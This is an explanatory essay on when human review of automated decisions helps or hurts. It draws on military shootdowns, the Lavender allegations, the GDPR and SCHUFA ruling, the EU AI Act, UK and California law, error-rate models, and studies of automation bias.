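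Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's investigation. The ship's recorded data showed that the aircraft had been climbing, within a commercial air corridor, and transmitting a civilian identification code, all of which Aegis had measured correctly. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part, as crew members who expected an attack interpreted what they saw to match. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. Fogarty found that the captain had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, and the Pentagon disciplined no one.

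On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that they had followed their rules of engagement, and that the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The ministry attributed the shootdown largely to broad criteria for classifying missiles, weak training in spotting false alarms, missing communications equipment, and a probable fault in the device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. According to its inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

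On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance in the war, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles, so an object on the screen was far more likely to be friendly than hostile. A largely automatic protocol might suit a heavy missile attack, but the board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

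On the *Vincennes*, people misread accurate data. In the Tornado case, people acted on a wrong classification that they might have corrected if they had paused. These cases show that a person's decision can introduce an error as well as correct one. How often each happens is unclear from them, because investigators study the aircraft that crews shot down and rarely those they correctly spared.

### Systems that recommend targets

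Newer software that searches intelligence data for possible targets can leave the decision to a person, which seems to satisfy the demand for human approval, while reducing the attention that person can give each decision. If a system supplies ten times as many targets and the army hires no more analysts, they can give each target only a tenth as much attention. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, makes a similar point about kill chains that shrink from hours to minutes or seconds. Reviewers under this pressure may also succumb to automation bias.

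The most disputed example comes from Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that an AI system had generated 100 targets in one day, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year there. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published more serious allegations in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

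The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected.

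If Abraham's sources were right, though, the list would have contained about 3,700 people whom the software had wrongly linked to a militant group. Because the check only confirmed that a target was male, it would have missed nearly all the men among them.

### Dignity, accountability, speed and precision

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people because they cannot die or understand what it means to kill. On this view, even a lawful killing by an algorithm would treat the victim as an object to process. Susienka makes a similar argument about life sentences, although she excludes weapons from it.

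Soldiers already kill people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew fires at a map reference and may never see who was there. If dignity requires the attacker to consider each victim, it rules out most artillery. Defenders of the dignity argument could fairly reply that someone at least weighed who was likely to be at that map reference. But a commander who sends an autonomous drone to search a small patch of empty desert can also weigh who is likely to be there. The dignity argument is therefore more convincing against weapons that use sensors to find and attack people than against autonomous weapons in general. The ICRC makes roughly the same distinction.

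The argument for requiring a person's approval is weakest for missile defence, because a successful interception need not kill anyone. Speed also matters most here. If a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away travelling at 300 metres a second, it will arrive in 100 seconds. If ten arrive together and an operator must approve each interception, she has at most ten seconds for each. It makes more sense for her to decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, and then watch for mistakes. But as the Tornado crew's deaths show, a rule that allows automatic fire only at missiles protects aircraft only if the system can tell the two apart.

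Speed is a weaker reason for automating attacks than for automating defenses. A defender has to act before an incoming missile hits, but an army planning a strike can often wait. Sometimes it can't, as when a rocket launcher is about to drive away, and an opponent with faster weapons would add to the pressure. Even then, an army that waits too long for approval usually just loses the target, whereas a ship that waits too long to stop a missile may sink.

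Accountability is another reason to require human approval. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. Requiring approval identifies a person to hold responsible, but the *Vincennes* crew could be identified too, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target can't explain much about why the software chose it. A commander who orders a two-hour search may have more to answer for, because he chose the area and the hours and had time to think about both. The US Department of Defense's directive requires anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

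The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might eventually obey that law better than soldiers do, because a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself and feels neither fear nor anger. The *Vincennes* case gives this some support, since Fogarty blamed stress for much of what went wrong. But Arkin's claim is a prediction, and testing it would require trials against opponents who are trying to deceive the weapon. A more precise weapon could also do more harm overall. If it halved civilian deaths per strike but armies struck with it three times as often, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

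## When does the law require a human decision?

Civilian law rarely requires a person to make a particular decision. More often it limits what an organisation may decide without a person, or requires that someone be able to step in. These duties apply before any harm occurs, unlike rules on compensation.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts automated decisions. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, is a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in a case about credit scores. It sets out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

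If the benefit agency were in the EU and let its software suspend the cleaner's payments without a caseworker, that would meet all three conditions, since she is legally entitled to the money. Nobody is entitled to a loan, but being refused one can matter just as much. Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes before the GDPR's articles, therefore gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. A music app that picks the next song also decides automatically, but the effect on the listener is trivial.

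Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle. The cleaner doesn't have to object. The agency breaks the law by letting the software decide, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

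The agency has no contract with the cleaner, and consent means little from someone who needs the money for rent. But a parliament could pass a law authorising the software, and recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

When an organisation relies on the exception for contracts or consent, Article 22 still gives the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures", but the CJEU held that these must include the same three rights.

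People usually exercise the right to human intervention after the software has decided. Where an exception applies, the GDPR therefore permits a system with the human out of the loop, as long as people can reach a human afterwards.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each decision, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. *Spanish DPA’s guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that "solely" means without meaningful and active human participation. Guidance issued by EU data protection regulators in 2018 adds that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 would therefore still apply if an agency's caseworker clicked "confirm" without looking. It is less clear whether it would apply if she spent four minutes looking at two monthly totals,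 because the guidance sets no minimum time and doesn't list what she must see.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

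OQ went to court after the data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. The German court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA made a decision when it produced the score, because the score played a determining role. The court gave "decision" a broad meaning that could include a calculated probability. The calculation was fully automated, and the German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was too low.

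If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic of its scoring to OQ, because it would not have made the decision. The bank could not have explained it either, because banks generally don't have that information. A bank could also have told an employee to sign every refusal, and then argued that the decision was not solely automated. Under the judgment, the employee's signature doesn't help SCHUFA, because the score already counts as a decision.

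SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but only under one of the three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

It is less clear whether the judgment applies when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it, as the benefit agency does. The CJEU's reasoning about circumvention was specific to situations with three parties, and the cleaner would not fall into the same gap, since she could ask the agency about both the score and the suspension. But if caseworkers suspend nearly every claim the software flags, the score plays a determining role there too, and a court could well extend the judgment to such a case.

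This kind of test measures how often people follow a score, not how carefully they review it. As with the Durham police tool, people who usually agree with a score may still have checked it. A bank could also reduce the score's influence by approving a third of low-scoring applicants at random, without reviewing any of them. SCHUFA therefore protects people against a human step that changes nothing, but how strongly a score influences decisions is only a rough guide to whether someone exercised judgement.

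### What the AI Act requires of developers

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain decisions, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring, policing and public benefits, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The Act does not cover military systems.

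Article 14 places most of its duties on the "provider", roughly the developer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. The safeguards must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

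The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

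The agency's software would do well on the last two, because the caseworker can decline to suspend a payment and a manager could switch the system off. It would do badly on the first and third, because the caseworker's screen leaves out the paydays. The developer could fix this by displaying the paydays, or at least by warning that some months contain two.

The duty concerning automation bias requires the provider only to enable reviewers to *remain aware* of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system. A caseworker can know about that tendency and still give in to it when 119 other files are waiting. A notice on her screen might count as compliance even if it had no effect on what she did.

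Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. A system with a human on the loop could comply if that person had the necessary abilities and the arrangement suited the risk.

### Two people must confirm a face match

The Act does require people in the loop for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance by their physical features, for instance by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a database. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system (recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

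A second check helps most if it is independent of the first. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But if the second verifier sees that the first has confirmed the match and simply agrees, the rate stays at one in five. The word "separately" seems meant to prevent this, but two people working separately can still make the same mistake when the faces look alike.

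The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

A weaker rule applies when police use AI to identify people in existing recordings. They may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the duties of deployers. They must also request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. This requirement does not apply when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

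### What deployers must do, and when

Article 26 requires the deployer of any high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This duty matters because a deployer can make a well-designed override button useless, for example by disciplining caseworkers who override too often or by setting a target that leaves four minutes for each file. The article doesn't mention time, though "necessary support" could arguably include enough of it.

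Deployers have other duties that could help the cleaner. They must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and calendar-month totals are a poor match for four-weekly wages. They must monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

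None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were delayed. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to certain regulated products.

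Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. But if a system is intended for public authorities, its developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The benefit agency could therefore install its software in November 2027, leave the design unchanged, and have until August 2030 to meet the oversight rules. The GDPR would apply throughout.

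The Omnibus also weakened a wider training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to help staff develop it. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps the stricter requirement for trained reviewers of high-risk systems.

### Britain relaxes its rule and California adds one

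The UK kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but has since loosened the one on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 repealed Article 22 of the UK version and replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The change took effect in February 2026.

The EU generally prohibits significant decisions made by automated means alone, with some exceptions. The UK now generally allows them, provided that organisations tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps the stricter approach mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data. A British benefit agency could therefore let its software suspend the cleaner's payments based on her wages without first finding an exception, but would face tighter limits if the software also used her medical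 records.

UK law is clearer than EU law about what counts as human involvement. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a token click should not count. When organisations assess whether a person's involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling produced the decision. But the UK now permits most solely automated decisions, so an organisation gains less by pretending that a person was involved.

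California, by contrast, will forbid employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or fire an employee. The governor signed the law, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027 (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

If an employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision, and must describe the employee's data on request. The law does not define "primarily relies", and *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts litigation over its meaning.

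A weakness of the corroboration rule is that it lets a reviewer rely on the same data that produced the output, instead of other evidence such as personnel files, work product and interviews with witnesses. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer because her faulty scanner recorded only half the boxes she packed. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find that it supports the recommendation, while one who talks to her supervisor may learn that the scanner was faulty. Both reviews could satisfy the law, but only the second has much chance of catching the error. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), which announced the bill, promised "independent verification", but the enacted law does not require it.

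The law is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as independent contractors. An earlier version of SB 947 would have let workers sue for damages, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Under the final version, the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty.

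### Do organisations have to prove that review works?

California comes closest to requiring proof. If someone shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must demonstrate either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This gives employers a reason to keep records of what reviewers looked at. But proof that a review took place does not show that the reviewers would notice a faulty scanner.

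The EU's GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, including the accuracy of personal data. However, the safeguards in Article 22 apply only to solely automated decisions, so they do not apply when a person takes a meaningful part, even if that person makes more mistakes than the software did.

Under the AI Act, regulators could interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors. The text sets no error rate, no minimum time per case and no test for reviewers. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these could be more specific. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Ben Green, who studies how governments use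 algorithms, has criticised oversight policies more broadly for assuming that people can do the job assigned to them.

The agency could easily test this directly by mixing 50 old flags that it knows were wrong into a caseworker's normal files and counting how many she overrides. If she overrides 45, she is good at catching errors of that kind, but if she overrides only five, her review gives claimants little protection. None of these laws expressly requires the agency to measure how well its caseworkers catch errors.

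## When does a human reviewer make decisions better?

A caseworker who overrides 45 out of 50 wrong flags can still make the agency's decisions worse, because she may also override correct ones. The effect of review on accuracy depends on how often reviewers make each kind of override and how often the software is wrong.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

Consider a system that makes yes-or-no decisions and a reviewer who checks every one. Three numbers determine the result:

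- *e* is the system's error rate.
- *c* is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer spoils by overriding them.

After review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed and the ones she introduced, so the error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without her it would be *e*. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces:

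*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose she corrects half of the system's errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 5.7% | 57 | 28 | 28 | 57 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |

The same reviewer improves the worst of these systems but nearly doubles the errors of the best. The break-even error rate is *f* / (*c* + *f*), or about 5.7% here. At an error rate of 2%, there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so a reviewer who catches half the errors must spoil less than about 1% of the correct outputs to reduce the total number of errors.

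The number of overrides also limits how much a reviewer can improve decisions. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that people who use RisCanvi, a Catalan tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Even if every override were correct, review could lower the error rate by only 3.2 percentage points.

The model assumes that someone can establish the right answer afterwards, that all errors are equally bad, and that *c* and *f* stay the same when the system improves. The last assumption is doubtful because people tend to defer more to a system that is usually right, which could lower both numbers. If a deferential reviewer checked 1,000 files from the 2% system, correcting 20% of errors and spoiling 0.2% of correct outputs, she would fix four errors and introduce two. An agency might not think a net reduction of two errors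 is worth having someone read 1,000 files.

Errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose the caseworker reviews only flagged claims, and the agency considers a wrongful suspension four times as bad as a missed fraud. Of 1,000 flags, 20 are wrong. She saves ten honest claimants from suspension and lets 29 fraudulent claims through. Her review still raises the number of errors from 20 to 39, but it reduces the harm from the equivalent of 80 missed frauds to about 69. With this weighting, the break-even error rate drops to about 1.5%.

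Review can also do more harm than good when some errors are worse than others. If software flags 1,000 scans as showing cancer and 100 of the flags are wrong, the reviewer in the table would clear 50 healthy patients but also dismiss 27 cancers. Total errors would fall from 100 to 77, but hardly anyone would consider that an improvement.

### What experiments have found

Experiments that compare a person alone, a machine alone and the two together measure the net effect of both kinds of override. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations so that researchers can combine experiments with different scoring systems.

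On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came in decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, as someone reviewing a benefit claim does (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

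Which partner was better at the task mattered more. The combination outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In one of the experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone were 55% accurate with the reviews, and together with the AI they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. With the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the combination reached 90%.

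Since the AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, the difference must come from *c* and *f*. Participants reduced the error rate in the bird task from 27% to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. In the hotel review task, the error rate rose to 31%, so participants must have spoiled at least 4 of every 73 correct answers, and more if they also corrected some errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

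The averages cover very different experiments, many of them with crowdworkers or students. They also compare the combination with whichever partner does better alone, which an organisation may not know in advance. A hospital that doesn't know whether its doctors or its software make fewer mistakes might reasonably use both rather than guess which is better.

The AI in those experiments mostly predates today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies of generative AI and extract the numbers, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the earlier experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The −0.35 figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not test the AI by itself, and it shrinks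 to −0.20 without outliers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can show that AI helps them, but not whether the software would do better without human review. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, physicians named the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with AI and 62% without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who check the paperwork when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. An AI assistant made them 5.3 percentage points more accurate and cut their review time by 24% to 34%. These results are good reasons for hospitals and courts to give staff the tools.

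*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who used a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who did not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted group. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed such studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone, though they consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

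### When people adjust the wrong estimates

Overall scores don't show which outputs people change. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) recorded these changes in an experiment with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Participants predicted how US high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could choose estimates from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it first.

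Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But their adjustments slightly raised the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

The participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply confirming what they saw. But they changed only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the estimates with smaller errors. When they did change the worst estimates, they made smaller adjustments.

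One possible reason is that participants had only the facts the model used. If a student with an unpromising profile scored very well on the test, nothing on the screen showed it. A caseworker who sees only two monthly totals has the same problem, but one who phones the employer can learn facts missing from the software's data. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that their result may depend on the reviewers' expertise and information.

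Participants who could adjust the estimates also felt more confident in their predictions, although these were less accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which tested a new interface for checking AI agents' work. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that review is working.

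### Must the machine be better than people?

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argue that a high-stakes tool should generally make considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. Drawing on research into how people supervise machines, they argue that people stay alert when a tool is plainly unreliable but stop checking when it nearly always works, and that training does little to prevent this. If the tool is almost perfect, their inattention hardly matters. The danger comes from tools that work well enough for people to trust them but still make serious mistakes.

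The error model supports this rule in one situation, when an expert given a tool stops checking it altogether. Both *c* and *f* then fall to zero, and the error rate after review is the tool's own. If the expert is wrong in 8% of cases when she works alone, the tool is an improvement only if its error rate is below 8%. Requiring considerably fewer errors adds a safety margin.

If she stays alert, the rule can be too strict. A tool with a 10% error rate is worse than she is, but with *c* at 50% and *f* at 3%, the two together are wrong in 7.7% of cases. The bird classifier was also worse than people alone, but it helped them reach 90% accuracy. Zerilli and his co-authors would still allow a plainly inferior tool, with great caution, where it has information that people lack, because people are less likely to defer to a tool that is plainly worse.

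Their threshold also does not determine whether anyone should review a tool that passes it. A tool with a 2% error rate is far more accurate than the expert, whose rate is 8%. If the reviewer in the table checked the tool's outputs, the error rate would rise to 3.9%, which is lower than the expert's but almost twice the tool's own. Zerilli and his co-authors recommend dividing up the decision in such cases and keeping people from interfering with the parts that software does better.

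One example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents. The software it planned to introduce in 2018 could accept simple claims but not decline any, and passed the rest to staff.

A reviewer can be more useful if she sees only the doubtful cases. Suppose the system with the 2% error rate makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 15 of them are among the 100 cases it marks as uncertain. If she reviews only those 100, she corrects seven or eight errors and introduces two or three, which leaves about 15 errors, compared with 39 if she reviewed all 1,000 cases.

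This works only if the system's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, though it did not test how well reviewers perform. In their newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but they caution that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

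An organisation that wants to stop reviewing needs evidence that its system's error rate is below *q*, the break-even point under which skipping review is acceptable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/*q* error-free audits. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of *n* random audits all being clean would be (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. The agency would need about 53 clean audits for a break-even point of 5.7%, and about 200 for 1.5%.

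In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. He proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

### Disasters, irreversible acts and unfamiliar cases

An organisation may accept somewhat lower accuracy so that a person can answer for its decisions. It may also keep a reviewer because average accuracy does not show which errors she prevents. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) point out that rare errors in radiology or bail decisions can be extremely harmful, so including people may be worthwhile if they prevent some of those errors, even where AI is more accurate on average.

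Suppose one of the 2% system's 20 errors would do 100 times as much harm as any other. The reviewer in the table adds a net 20 or so ordinary errors, but she still reduces the expected harm if she has more than a one-in-five chance of catching the disastrous error and never makes a disastrous one herself. The agency cannot assume that she will notice the worst errors most easily, since the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment did not.

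Audits are also less helpful for disastrous errors, because these are so rare. To show that a system makes such an error less than once in 100,000 cases, an organisation would need to audit about 300,000 cases and find none. Few organisations could afford that, so most may have to decide about human review without knowing how often disasters would happen.

The case for human review in advance is stronger when an action can't be undone. If an AI agent asks permission to delete a company's only copy of its records, wrongly approving the request destroys them permanently, whereas wrongly refusing it only delays the deletion. A reviewer can therefore wrongly refuse many such requests and still do more good than harm. This reasoning fails when waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as with an incoming missile. Where an organisation can easily undo a decision, correcting it after a complaint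 may work as well as reviewing every case beforehand.

A system's past error rate may not apply to unfamiliar cases. Suppose the agency's software had a 2% error rate when few claimants were paid every four weeks, and then a large supermarket switches to four-weekly pay. In a month with two paydays, the software would wrongly flag nearly all the honest claimants who work there, so its error rate among them would be close to 100%. A reviewer who could see the paydays could clear these claimants with little risk of overturning a correct flag.

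*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) mentions the common argument that people are better at such edge cases, but also cites evidence that people cannot make AI systems more accurate. Both could be true, because a reviewer may improve decisions in a few unusual cases and do more harm in ordinary ones. The agency would then do best to send her the claims from the supermarket's staff and leave the rest to the software, but someone would first have to notice that the supermarket had changed how it pays people.

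## Why do reviewers miss the machine's errors?

The way an organisation divides work between a reviewer and a machine can make the machine's errors harder to notice and weaken the skills she needs to catch them, so a reviewer who misses half of the errors isn't necessarily careless. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

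### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider its operator unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

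A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer processes more information than she can, and faster, she can judge only whether its results look acceptable. Taking over is also harder than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong, yet she has had less practice than an operator who runs the plant by hand every day.

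Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned the job manually, and that later generations of operators would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would so rarely have to intervene. She based her argument on engineering practice and earlier psychology rather than a single experiment, but researchers have since tested parts of it.

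### Watching for rare errors

Most of what a reviewer sees is correct, and people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%, partly because they gave up searching sooner.

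These people had no machine advising them, and checking a benefit claim is not a visual search. But if the same thing happens at the benefit agency, the caseworker will catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves and its errors become rarer. Testing her with flags known to be wrong could then overstate the share she normally catches, because errors would be more common in the test than in her usual work.

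In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between better and worse periods. Participants who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures, so boredom alone did not explain the misses. Those with other work had shifted their attention away from a machine that seemed predictable.

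### Automation bias

Reviewers can also look carefully at a case and still accept a wrong answer. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested this with 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

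| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

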